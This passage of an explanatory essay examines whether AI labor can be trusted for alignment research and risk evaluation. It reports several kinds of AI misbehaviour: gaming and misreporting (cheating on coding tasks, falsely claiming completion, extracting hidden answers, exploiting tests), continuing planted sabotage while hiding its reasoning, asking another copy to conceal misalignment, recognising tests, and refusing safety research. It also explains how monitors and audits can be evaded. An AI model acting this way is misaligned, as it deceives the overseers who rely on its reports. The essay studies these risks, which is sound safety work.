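Both of those papers were visibly bad. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of AISI explain how research that looks good could still mislead people, even if the first AIs to do research aren't scheming.

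Bowkis and colleagues imagine a series of AI agents, each of which helps people decide whether the next one is safe. The research leads to an overall safety assessment, which uses all the evidence to estimate the probability that the next agent is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys the agent, and it joins the work on its own successor. The researchers may fail to find a way to align the next agent, but at least know that they have failed. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned about a worse case, in which the assessment is wrong and everyone believes it.

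This could happen because the assessment depends on hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. A task is fuzzy if nobody can state exactly what counts as success. Many fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can't write down precise rules for spotting a bus in a photograph, but they rarely make mistakes when they look for one. On a hard-to-supervise task, human judgment is systematically flawed. In the 19th century, for example, physicists widely believed that light traveled through an invisible medium called the aether, although they had no good evidence for it.

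Physicists eventually corrected that mistake because experiments contradicted it. In alignment, people might discover a similar mistake only after deploying a misaligned AI. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that AI researchers have to do these tasks reliably the first time.

They single out two of these tasks. The first is deciding what a test result means. Giving a model a real chance to take over would be too dangerous, so researchers rely on proxies. They test models for honesty, study weaker models that they have trained to misbehave, or use probes to read a model's internal activity. Someone then has to judge how much each result reveals about the system they want to deploy. The second is combining all these uncertain results into one estimate.

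People also make mistakes at both tasks. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why an AI's mistakes may be harder to find:

- Training on human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose a model tends to make 100 kinds of error, and people can recognize 90 of them. Training might remove those 90, which is a great improvement, but reviewers with the same blind spots would then catch none of the remaining ten.
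- AI systems make unfamiliar errors. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which the model under test could see. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might not think to look for it.
- Agents can produce far more research than people have time to read carefully.
- The eventual solution may depend on ideas that people can't follow at all.

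The problem gets worse once agents also design the measures of success. People designed the benchmarks and scores for Chen and Wen's experiments. If an agent designs a flawed score and thousands of other agents work to raise it, the flaw affects everything they produce.

Current models often present bad work as good. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29 percent of samples. People caught these errors, so they are evidence that models do this, but not of how many errors go unnoticed. Bowkis and colleagues don't estimate how likely a catastrophically wrong assessment is, but they make a good case that one could happen without anyone intending it.

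Bowkis and colleagues' argument also challenges the order of Carlsmith's plan, which would start with empirical research because people can check it. They point out that an apparently precise job, such as searching a model for bad behavior, involves many small judgments about which behavior to look for, how to set up the test and how to interpret the results. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment made these kinds of judgments badly. They could run any experiment they wanted, but they chose poor data and drew conclusions that were far too broad. People may therefore need good judgment from AI systems earlier than Carlsmith hopes.

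### Ten passed tests with a shared flaw

Even if every study is sound, people can reach a false conclusion by treating related studies as independent. To see how large this effect can be, suppose a new model has a 20 percent chance of being misaligned, and researchers give it ten tests. A safe model always passes, and a misaligned model passes each test 30 percent of the time. The new model passes all ten.

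If the tests are independent, the chance that a misaligned model would pass all of them is 0.3 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.0000059. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives the chance that this model is misaligned:

(0.2 × 0.0000059) / (0.2 × 0.0000059 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.0000015

That is about 1.5 in a million, and most people would probably feel safe deploying the model. Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that all ten tests share a flaw that lets any misaligned model pass. For instance, they might all rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave. A misaligned model would then pass all ten tests about 10 percent of the time:

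(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.024

The remaining risk is about 2.4 percent, more than 16,000 times as high, although no individual test result has changed. The table shows how the risk falls as the model passes more tests.

| Tests passed | Risk if the tests are independent | Risk with a 10% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 7.0% | 8.5% |
| 2 | 2.2% | 4.3% |
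| 5 | 0.06% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.00015% | 2.4% |

Because the ten tests may share a flaw, they provide slightly less reassurance than two independent tests would. Another ten tests of the same kind would leave the risk at 2.4 percent, because almost all of the remaining risk comes from the chance that the flaw exists. One test without the flaw would cut the risk to about 0.7 percent, even if a misaligned model had the same 30 percent chance of passing it. To reduce the risk to one in a thousand using only the original kind of test, the researchers would have to be about 99.6 percent sure that there was no shared flaw.

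AI labor makes it very easy to produce more tests, but much harder to know whether they are independent. Copies of the same model share the same training and probably many blind spots. Human reviewers also share biases, and whole fields can make the same mistaken assumption. Bowkis and colleagues warn that the connections between studies can change suddenly. If a new model learns to interfere with its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't do this becomes unreliable at once.

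An agent could choose the few most important studies for people to examine closely, but people would then have to trust its judgment about what is important. Engineers who assess the safety of other complex systems have proposed diagrams that map how pieces of evidence depend on each other, and Bowkis and colleagues think such methods may help. But a diagram can only include connections that someone has thought of, and in this example the danger comes from one that nobody has noticed.

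### Two remedies and their gaps

Since human approval isn't a reliable guide on these tasks, Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train AI systems to do them well.

When people can't reliably grade a task, developers could train a system on a related task that people can grade and hope that the skill carries over. For example, developers might want a system that can design an experiment to test whether a model is honest. Nobody can reliably grade such a design, but people can grade predictions about the results of existing honesty tests, so developers could train the system to make those predictions. If the existing tests are poor, however, the system could become very good at predicting their results without learning anything more about honesty. To find out whether the skill had carried over, people would need to grade the system's experiment designs, which they can't reliably do.

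A good enough theory of how skills carry over from one task to another would solve this problem, because people could then predict the result without measuring it. Carlsmith hopes that large numbers of automated experiments will help produce such a theory. But if AI systems do most of those experiments, people will have to check the experiments too.

The other remedy is scalable oversight. People could break a hard judgment into smaller ones, or have two AI systems debate an answer until they reach a single point that a person can decide. Bowkis and colleagues find gaps in the existing methods. Some of the smaller questions will still be hard. For example, a judge might have to decide how much an experiment on a small model trained to scheme reveals about a large model that wasn't. Splitting the problem still helps if each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but nobody knows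 how often that is true in alignment research.

The second gap appears when people put the answers back together. Debate works best when a conclusion follows logically from a set of steps, because one false step is then enough to refute it. A safety assessment combines many probabilities that may depend on one another. In the ten-test example, a judge could correctly estimate each test's error rate separately and still arrive at a combined figure of 1.5 in a million when the real figure was 2.4 percent.

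The two remedies could support each other, since better oversight would let people check whether a skill had carried over. To study both, Bowkis and colleagues want tasks that are hard for the judge but have answers someone else knows. Non-experts could judge work that experts can grade, or AI systems could try to continue research projects that people finished after the systems' training data ends. They also suggest having agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people have time to check. A second AI system would try to predict the original findings from the new studies alone, which would show how much those studies had left out.

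Their most direct proposal is a contest in which one team would instruct an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team would look for them with AI help. The organizers would know where the errors were, so they could measure how many the second team missed and which kinds were hardest to find.

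## Would AI systems sabotage the safety work they are given?

Bowkis and colleagues worry about AI systems that do research and mislead people by accident, while Carlsmith's objection about differential sabotage concerns systems that do so deliberately, mainly in safety work.

An AI system with hidden aims might sabotage safety research while doing other work well. A better way to detect hidden aims could lead people to discover the system's own aims and train them away, whereas a faster training method wouldn't threaten it and might make its successors more powerful. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Carlsmith imagines such systems being happy to help with capabilities research but interfering with alignment research. A company that saw excellent work from its AI programmers could therefore wrongly conclude that its AI safety researchers were reliable too.

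This weakens the reassurance Carlsmith takes from companies' commercial reasons to fix cheating and flattery, because sabotage that affected only safety work might not hurt their business until it was too late.

An AI system that can't disempower humanity itself could still sabotage safety research and so help to build one that can. According to *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems*, a 2024 essay, a more capable successor would probably carry out any takeover, but the decisive mistake would come earlier, around the time most alignment research passes from people to AI. This risk complicates the useful-but-safe window, and Carlsmith allows for it by requiring that systems in the window also be unable to cause a catastrophe through their research. For alignment research, the window therefore depends on good checks on the research as well as good security.

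### What sabotage would require

Three things have to be true of the same AI system:

1. It has hidden aims that safety work threatens. For Carlsmith, scheming requires a system that understands its own situation, makes plans and has long-term goals. UK AISI suggested a narrower motive in November 2025: training might have taught a model to guard what it and later models are able to do, even at the expense of the job its developers built it for.
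2. It can tell which work matters. A system that spoiled tasks at random would soon look incompetent, and people would stop using it.
3. It has a good chance of going unnoticed, including by people who return to the work months later.

Some evidence already supports the second condition. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models as coding assistants inside an AI company. They confirmed no cases of sabotage, but two of the models frequently refused to help with safety research. These refusals were open, whereas sabotage is hidden, but they show that a model can recognize safety research and treat it differently.

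The first condition is much less certain. Carlsmith considered it quite unlikely that the models of early 2025 were scheming. He also points out that a research field can have a long-term goal without every AI system in it having one. A system that runs one experiment and reports the result may not need any goal about what happens afterwards. This is a good reason to give AI systems short, limited tasks, though developers are under pressure to assign longer, broader ones. In Chen and colleagues' work, for instance, one model spent about 60 hours on a single project. That takes planning, but it doesn't require a goal that outlasts the project.

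Some people Carlsmith has talked to believe that any AI system capable of serious science would be a schemer by default. They think such a system would start asking what it really wanted and discover that this differed from what people want. Carlsmith doesn't try to refute this view in detail, but he notes that it implies strong predictions about how much science people will be able to do with AI systems that aren't scheming.

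### Withheld effort, planted flaws and honest mistakes

A saboteur could withhold effort, which researchers call sandbagging, or plant flaws in its work. These have quite different effects, as the toy example of a frontier and a safety range shows. Suppose the frontier advances four units a year and honest AI labor would advance the edge of the safety range at the same rate, so a developer stays two units inside the range.

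If the AI systems withhold effort, the range might grow by only three units a year, but the developer can see that progress is disappointing and slow down, so the main loss is time. If they plant flaws, the range might also grow by three units a year while the developer believes it is growing by four. After two years, the developer will have reached the edge but will mistakenly believe it has two units to spare.

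Honest mistakes can look like sabotage. In *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi discusses a 24-hour, $10,000 study in which Anthropic's model Opus 5 did nothing for eight hours. He thinks a smart user would have stepped in, and suspects that someone had set the model's effort level too high. Nothing here suggests sabotage, but someone who saw only the poor result could not have known whether the cause was a bad setting, a lack of ability or deliberate idleness.

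An AI system's intent matters because errors it deliberately hides are more likely to survive review. Carlsmith compares this to a manager checking an employee's code. The manager might catch ordinary bugs but miss one that the employee had worked to hide. The review is still adequate if the manager also has good reason to think the employee is honest, but it provides much less assurance otherwise. Physics and biology have a good record of correcting errors, but Carlsmith notes that they have rarely had many researchers trying to make the field fail.

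### Why safety work is more exposed

People can sometimes check a result, and so safely accept it, almost regardless of who produced it. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI system that claims to have found the two prime factors of a large number. People can multiply the factors and see whether they get that number.

In much capabilities research, bad work is fairly easy to detect. If an AI system proposes a poor training method, the new model scores badly or the training run fails, and the company tries something else. A saboteur could still slow the company down, but it would have trouble persuading anyone that a weak model was strong.

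Weak safety work may go unnoticed. Suppose an AI system designs a test for hidden aims, but the test can't detect them. Every model passes, which is also what would happen if the test worked and every model was safe. The developer may find out that the test doesn't work only after deploying an unsafe model. Some safety work, such as Chen and colleagues' attempts to raise benchmark scores, has clearer results, so the danger is greatest where people have to interpret the evidence.

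The same problem affects risk evaluation. An AI system trying to get its successor released could ignore a dangerous ability, and readers would take its report as good news. Sabotaged forecasts are easier to catch because people can compare them with what happens, though for a catastrophe that check would come too late. An AI system monitoring an agreement could ignore a forbidden training run, and its report would look the same as if everyone had complied. Investigators could test the monitor by staging violations, as long as it can't tell which ones are staged.

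Carlsmith is generally less worried about these other uses than about alignment research, because he thinks people are better at judging work on forecasting, cybersecurity or ways to monitor computer chips, so sabotage would be harder to get away with. That seems right for the tools, since engineers can test a chip. The argument is less reassuring about the judgments people make with those tools, such as whether a country's explanation for its electricity use is believable.

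### What tests found in 2026

Anthropic already uses Claude models to generate training data, write research code, monitor other AI agents and assess whether new models are aligned. In January 2026 it described the worst case as a Claude model that deliberately puts bugs in code or designs flawed experiments, which could make the next model less safe. Anthropic's results suggested that its pre-release audit would detect a current Claude model that was overtly trying to sabotage the company. The audit might still miss a competent schemer, which would hide its sabotage.

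Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) puts sabotage first among the dangers from AI systems acting on their own. The company bases its case partly on what it would expect before testing a model: its experience with earlier models, the behavior its training rewards, and the difficulty of producing a research model that is consistently or subtly misaligned. The rest of the case comes from its alignment tests, which found no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals but found limited misalignment in some contexts.

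The most direct outside evidence is UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, published in April. AISI tested the Anthropic models Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and early versions of Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Each model acted as a research agent inside an AI company and carried out whole tasks without human help. The 297 scenarios differed in the research's purpose, its method, and whether it would threaten the tested model's continued operation. AI graders and human reviewers then searched the records for sabotage.

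Kirk, Souly and colleagues found no case of sabotage that a model had started by itself. The AI graders flagged some cases, but the human reviewers concluded that the graders were wrong. The two newest models also almost never refused to help. The researchers report in the full paper that all the models sometimes completed only part of a task. This probably reflects ordinary limitations, but deliberately withheld effort would look the same.

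Even without any deception, 297 scenarios with no sabotage can't rule out a low rate of sabotage. If we treat the scenarios as independent trials, a model that sabotaged 1 percent of such tasks would have about a 5 percent chance of passing them all. A company that gave this model a million safety tasks would get about 10,000 sabotaged results. The scenarios also can't cover every situation in which a model might have a reason to interfere.

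Deception is a bigger problem. All four models could reliably distinguish AISI's scenarios from real use when asked, though they may not consider the difference unprompted. A scheming model that did notice would behave well throughout, as an honest model would, so adding more scenarios of the same kind wouldn't help tell them apart.

AISI also tested whether models would continue sabotage that was already under way. A separate model produced the beginning of a realistic attempt to sabotage a piece of research, and the tested model had to take over as if the earlier work were its own. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for Sonnet 4.6, 3 percent for Opus 4.6 and 0 percent for Opus 4.7. When the earlier record included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its private reasoning contradicted what it told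 the user in 65 percent of cases, compared with 5 to 8 percent for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISI doesn't know the reason for this difference.

This situation is artificial, so the 7 percent isn't an estimate of how often Mythos Preview would sabotage research in practice. The situation is more relevant to teams of AI agents, where one model may take over another's project. The 65 percent figure is also a reason to read a model's reasoning, since someone who saw only the final reports would have missed many of these contradictions. But this check works only while models write down their reasoning in a form people can follow.

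In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, which describes the tests the company ran on the model, reported no new concerning alignment properties. It compares Opus 5 with Anthropic's Fable 5, which is at least as capable overall and which the company had rated a very low alignment risk. Zvi quotes the company's risk rating for Opus 5 as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview".

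*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* criticizes the same "very low" verdict for an earlier model. It argues that the reassurance goes beyond the evidence in places, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. The tests may not measure what Anthropic wants to know, the model may recognize that it is being tested, and the AI judges that grade its behavior are very similar to it. Anthropic had decided against a new risk report for Opus 4.8 because the model was no more advanced than Mythos Preview. Comparison with a more capable model is reasonable evidence of how much harm a new model could do, but weaker evidence of its motives, because a less capable model could still have worse ones.

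### How well the replies work

Carlsmith's main reply is that people can test results without trusting whoever produced them. If an AI system claims that a training method makes models more honest, another team can repeat the experiment on different models. He is therefore more hopeful about getting sound experimental work than sound conceptual work from AI systems that might be scheming. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky, who points out that people spent ten years unable to decide whether he or Christiano was right about alignment, although both are honest humans. An argument from an AI system that might be lying would be even harder to judge.

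Independent tests also can't directly reveal good work that an AI system never handed over. Carlsmith hypothesizes that AI systems may be unable to sandbag on tasks that people can check, because developers can train them on the results. Even if he is right, this helps least with conceptual research, which is hardest to check.

Different AI systems can also check one another, for example by debating whether a result is sound. This makes sabotage harder if their aims or blind spots differ, so copies of one model provide much less protection. In AISI's test of inherited sabotage, the models rarely continued the sabotage, which is mildly encouraging. But a useful checker also has to notice the problem and report it, and a model that doesn't continue the sabotage may still fail to do that.

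Another reason for hope is that a saboteur has to avoid being caught even once. If reviewers had a 5 percent chance of recognizing each planted flaw, they would have a 40 percent chance of catching at least one out of ten, and a 99 percent chance of catching at least one out of a hundred. A proven case would be a strong reason to doubt every other result from the same model, and Carlsmith hopes that evidence of danger would help motivate restraint. The risk of being caught should discourage widespread sabotage, but it protects people much less against a system that sabotages only one crucial result. The argument also assumes that people could prove intent, but a planted flaw may look just like the mistakes that honest models often make. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) suggests that even finding deliberate sabotage is hard, although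 current models don't appear to attempt it on their own.

Carlsmith thinks developers who believe their AI systems are scheming should first look for a different plan, such as restraint. He would consider using the systems only if people could check the work thoroughly, get the systems' full effort and close off other ways for them to do harm. Even then, the use should be temporary and aimed mainly at research that lets developers rule out scheming in later systems. A schemer would have more reason to sabotage this research than any other, so people would need to be able to reproduce the important results without its help.

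## Using AI to measure and forecast AI risk

Before developers give an AI system safety work, they need to know how far they can trust it. Designing tests, running them and interpreting the results takes a lot of work. Carlsmith would use AI labor at every stage, including to build deliberately flawed models for study and to forecast future risks. By late 2026, AI systems were running many tests and reading far more records than people could, while people still chose what to look for and made the final judgments.

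### What AI does and what people decide

People usually choose which dangers to test for. Chen and colleagues describe a process in which people choose or build the benchmarks, AI agents search for training methods that score well, and people refine the best methods. But once people have chosen a topic, AI systems can write much of a test and run it without help.

Reading the results is also largely automated at Anthropic, where about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an automated system reviews their work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of these, or one in 2,000, reach people, who decide what to do about them. Because software selects those 50, the human reviewers may never learn about a kind of problem that it consistently overlooks.

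Anthropic used deliberately flawed models to test the audit it runs before releasing a model. It trained three models to delete data, damage code or give unhelpful answers, generally only during work inside the company. A human auditor and an automated auditing agent then examined these three and two normal models without knowing which were which. Anthropic bases its claim that its audit would catch an overt saboteur on this experiment. The AI agent helped search for the flaws, but Anthropic's researchers chose them, and none of the saboteurs had learned to hide.

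A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Carlsmith suggests that AI systems could help write and assess these arguments, but much of the outside criticism of Anthropic's safety cases has come from people at METR. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the company's claim that the risk of sabotage by two of its models was very low but not negligible. The following spring, METR (2026) concluded that the part on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. The report relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse to be much evidence. It also left out the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before fully automating it, which METR found six months later was probably happening at Anthropic.

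AI has done smaller parts of this work, such as checking calculations. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. From this figure, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, if the new code was as good as the old. Others at METR disagree with him. Kwa notes that only Claude, Anthropic's own model, checked his mathematics.

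### How Petri audits a model

Petri, the automated audit tool that Chen and colleagues used, is open source, and its name stands for Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions. Anthropic describes an audit that works roughly like this:

1. A researcher writes "seed instructions" for the audit. For example, they might ask whether a model working as an accounting assistant would hide an expensive mistake.
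2. An auditor model sets up the situation and talks to the model under test, which is called the target. The auditor can create imaginary tools and make up the results they return. It can also write the start of the target's reply, or go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.
3. The target responds, and the exchange continues until the auditor ends it.
4. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it from 0.0 to 1.0 on several scales.

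A high score for deception means the judge saw a lot of deception in that conversation. It isn't the probability that the target will deceive a real user. Averages can also hide differences between conversations. If 100 conversations have an average score of 0.1, the target may have been slightly evasive in all of them, or completely honest in 90 and as deceptive as possible in ten. A developer would probably respond differently to these two results, so people still need to read some transcripts.

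Anthropic released Petri in October 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* reports that the first tests covered 14 leading models and found problems such as deception. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios in January. Version 3.0 followed in May, when Anthropic handed development to Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit. Researchers can now adjust the auditor and the target separately, according to Mitchell's *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (2026).

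Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and AISI made it a major part of its tests for sabotage of AI research. Every alarm the AI graders raised in those tests proved false, so a developer that had relied only on the graders would have wrongly concluded that its models had committed sabotage.

Chen and colleagues' experiments are more encouraging. They chose their final training methods using other tests and ran Petri only at the end, so they had not selected any method for doing well on it. In conversations of one, three and five turns, models trained with the new methods did better than the untrained models on almost every failure. Petri scores also tended to improve as benchmark scores did. This agreement between two quite different ways of measuring the same failures is some reason to trust both.

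In another experiment, Chen and colleagues gave two larger models to teams of 12 agents, which spent a week trying to improve the models' scores on Petri audits. The scores improved, but once agents have worked to raise a Petri score, a good score is much weaker evidence that the model will behave well elsewhere. People then need a new test that the agents haven't optimized for.

### AI ratings of AI's share of research

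Anthropic has also used its models to measure how much of its research they do. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates", meaning it can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

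Claude led less than 1 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. By August it led or collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, but Anthropic found no area where it had reached AL5. Anthropic based these figures on internal records, including Slack messages, and acknowledges that its own models made the ratings.

Rating errors matter most at the boundary between AL3 and AL4. Suppose the models wrongly rated a tenth of the collaborative work as led by AI. Since roughly 65 percent of the work was collaborative, this would add about 6 or 7 percentage points to the share that Claude led. The same error in February would probably have pushed that month's figure above 1 percent, unless there was very little collaborative work then. A constant error is therefore unlikely to explain the whole increase. But over those six months, staff and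 agents may have changed how they recorded their work, which could have changed the ratings.

People could rate a random sample of the same tasks to see how often they agreed with the models. But people's own impressions of AI's contribution can be very unreliable. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's best internal model believed, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because the staff had answered quickly in informal polls and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

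METR used these polls, among other material, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out in November after 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff. METR asked how fast the models were improving rather than who did the work. It concluded that their abilities on well-specified tasks were growing about twice as fast as before, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, also with a lot of uncertainty. Researchers mostly used AI as an assistant, and people remained in control.

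METR's finding makes the index more believable as a sign that AI's role is growing, but it doesn't confirm the 26 percent figure. It also shows why the index can't be read as a measure of speed. Claude might lead a quarter of the work yet save little time if people still had to do the slowest parts.

### Forecasts and the problem of rare events

Carlsmith values forecasting for its clear feedback: once people know the outcome, they can score a forecast exactly, however persuasive it sounded. One common measure is the Brier score, in which the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

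Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A system gets its best expected score by reporting its actual estimate, even if readers would prefer more confidence. If it estimates that an event is 70 percent likely and reports that, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. If it reports 100 percent instead, its expected score is 0.30.

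Developers can train a system on thousands of questions whose answers are already known. They have to keep those answers out of its training data and search results, since a system that finds the outcome in an old news article will score very well without learning to forecast.

Finding out whether an AI forecaster is better than the best people takes many questions. Suppose its Brier score averages 0.01 better than a top human's, and the difference typically varies by about 0.15 from question to question. Both would have to answer around 900 of the same questions before the lead could be clearly distinguished from luck. Winning one season of a tournament such as the Metaculus Cup, where people and AI systems can forecast the same events, would be a good reason to take an AI forecaster seriously, but much weaker evidence that it was better than every human it had beaten.

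Even a real lead on such questions may not carry over to forecasting loss of control, which has never happened. Elections and wars have many precedents, and a forecaster can learn how often similar events occurred. Scores are also a weak test of small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 percent a year and another puts it at 0.1 percent. Ten years pass without a catastrophe. There was a 60 percent chance of this if the first forecaster was right and 99 percent if the second was, so a decade of evidence favors the second by less than two to one.

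Forecasters can make progress by asking about earlier steps toward a catastrophe. They might predict when a model will first complete a certain cyberattack, or how much AI will speed up research at a particular company. People have already forecast research speedups, and at least one well-informed expert seems to have been far off. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi recounts that Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The top of his range is the bottom of METR's. thezvi adds that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either.

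An AI forecaster might have done better, but it too would have had little evidence. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says that existing data are insufficient for forecasting the path of automated AI research, and that public knowledge depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. It warns that an extreme "intelligence explosion" may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. Even on this question, METR needed 11 weeks inside a company and still ended up with a wide range. Someone who forecast every earlier step correctly would still have to judge how likely those steps were to end in catastrophe.

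### Models that recognize a test

Test results can look too good if a model behaves differently when it knows that someone is testing it. If it always behaves well in the tests it recognizes, then:

measured rate of misbehavior = real rate × share of tests it doesn't recognize

A model that misbehaves in 10 percent of real situations, but never when it recognizes a test, will misbehave in only 1 percent of tests if it recognizes 90 percent of them. If researchers make the tests more realistic and it recognizes only half of them, the measured rate rises to 5 percent even though the model hasn't changed. A developer might wrongly conclude that the model had become five times more likely to misbehave.

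This is a problem for Petri, because its auditor invents the whole setting and may get details wrong. Version 2.0 added measures to make the conversations more realistic, and version 3.0 added a component called Dish for the same purpose. But the problem is not solved, since all four models in AISI's sabotage tests could recognize the scenarios when asked.

A judge may also have the same blind spots as the model it judges. In Chen and colleagues' main experiment, one copy of Claude Opus 4.8 checked code that other copies had written. If Opus 4.8 didn't recognize a certain shortcut as cheating, both the copies writing the code and the one checking it could miss the problem. Adding more judges of the same kind would help little, but a judge from another company should help if it hasn't learned the same mistakes.

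Developers can make this worse by training a model until it stops failing their tests. The model may have become safer, or it may have learned what is being tested. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* therefore proposes studying whether a developer's training may be hiding evidence of worse misalignment. An outsider who sees only the finished model is unlikely to be able to answer this question.

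### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June to find its time horizon at 50 percent reliability, but couldn't settle on how capable the model was. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it submitted work containing exploits to reveal the hidden tests.

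METR normally counts cheating as failure. It also worked out what would happen if it counted the attempts as successes or left them out:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Too high for METR's tasks to measure reliably |

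The few longest tasks have a large effect on the estimate. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the set, which METR (2026) had enlarged in January, take a person eight hours or more. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of similar length, solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40 percent if testers count cheating as failure, 57 percent if they exclude those attempts, and 70 percent if they count cheating as success. The first rate puts the model's time horizon below the length of those tasks, and the other two put it above.

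Each choice makes some sense. A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task, so counting cheating as success may greatly overstate its ability. But a model may cheat on a task it could have completed honestly, so counting cheating as failure may understate its ability. Leaving the attempts out avoids counting them either way, but it left METR without data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of the middle estimate is more than five years of full-time human work.

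METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other OpenAI test results and the long-term trend that Sol probably wasn't far ahead of other leading models, so it didn't believe that Sol could fully automate AI research. People therefore made the final judgment about a dangerous ability from indirect evidence, after the test designed to measure it had failed.

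Sol's open misbehavior somewhat reassured METR. OpenAI hadn't trained the model to keep its written reasoning free of bad intentions, and the company's monitoring had caught several incidents, which OpenAI shared with METR. METR thinks a company that can find these problems would probably notice more serious ones. If later models show far fewer problems, METR might become more worried, since those models may have learned to avoid detection. That is plausible because Sol reasoned about the test environment, and the incidents included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment.

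METR's argument is sensible, but it means that people can worry both when a model misbehaves openly and when it doesn't. Testers can tell whether the worry is justified only if they know how the developer trained the model and what the developer's monitors would have caught.

### Whether the evidence changes decisions

Automated evaluation already changes many small decisions at Anthropic. An automated monitor checks every action by the company's internal agents before it happens, usually within seconds. In August, the monitor analyzed more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 in total. These figures don't show how many of the blocked actions were dangerous, or how many dangerous actions got through. Letting a monitor stop one action is also much easier for a company than delaying a whole model.

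Evidence about GPT-5.6's capabilities may have led the US government to seek a more limited release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says that the company showed the government its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch. At the government's request, it began by giving access only to a small group of trusted partners. This doesn't show that AI-run tests persuaded officials to make the request.

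METR's findings at Anthropic present a harder choice because they concern the threshold that the company's policy sets for dramatic acceleration. thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra as saying that Anthropic appears to have crossed it already. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a reply from Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish, who agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised a report on where the company stands against its policy, along with new safety and security measures.

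Outsiders will struggle to judge whether that response is adequate. METR says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish replied that publishing the causes of the acceleration could help other developers speed up too, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. That is a serious reason for secrecy, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgment. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic also plans to embed outside evaluators with access similar to its employees'. They could examine the evidence without publishing it, but their findings would affect decisions only if someone had the power and the will to act on them.

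Companies can make bad news harder to ignore by agreeing in advance on how they will respond to a result, but they would also need to agree on how to calculate it. Suppose a company had promised extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 100 hours. Sol would have required them if cheating counted as success, but not if it counted as failure. If the company could choose the scoring rule after seeing both figures, its promise would do very little to constrain it.

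## Using AI to verify agreements on AI development

States that agreed to slow AI development would want to check whether their rivals were complying, and would have to do so without trusting one another or revealing military or commercial secrets. AI labor might make this easier, but how much it could help depends on what the agreement forbids.

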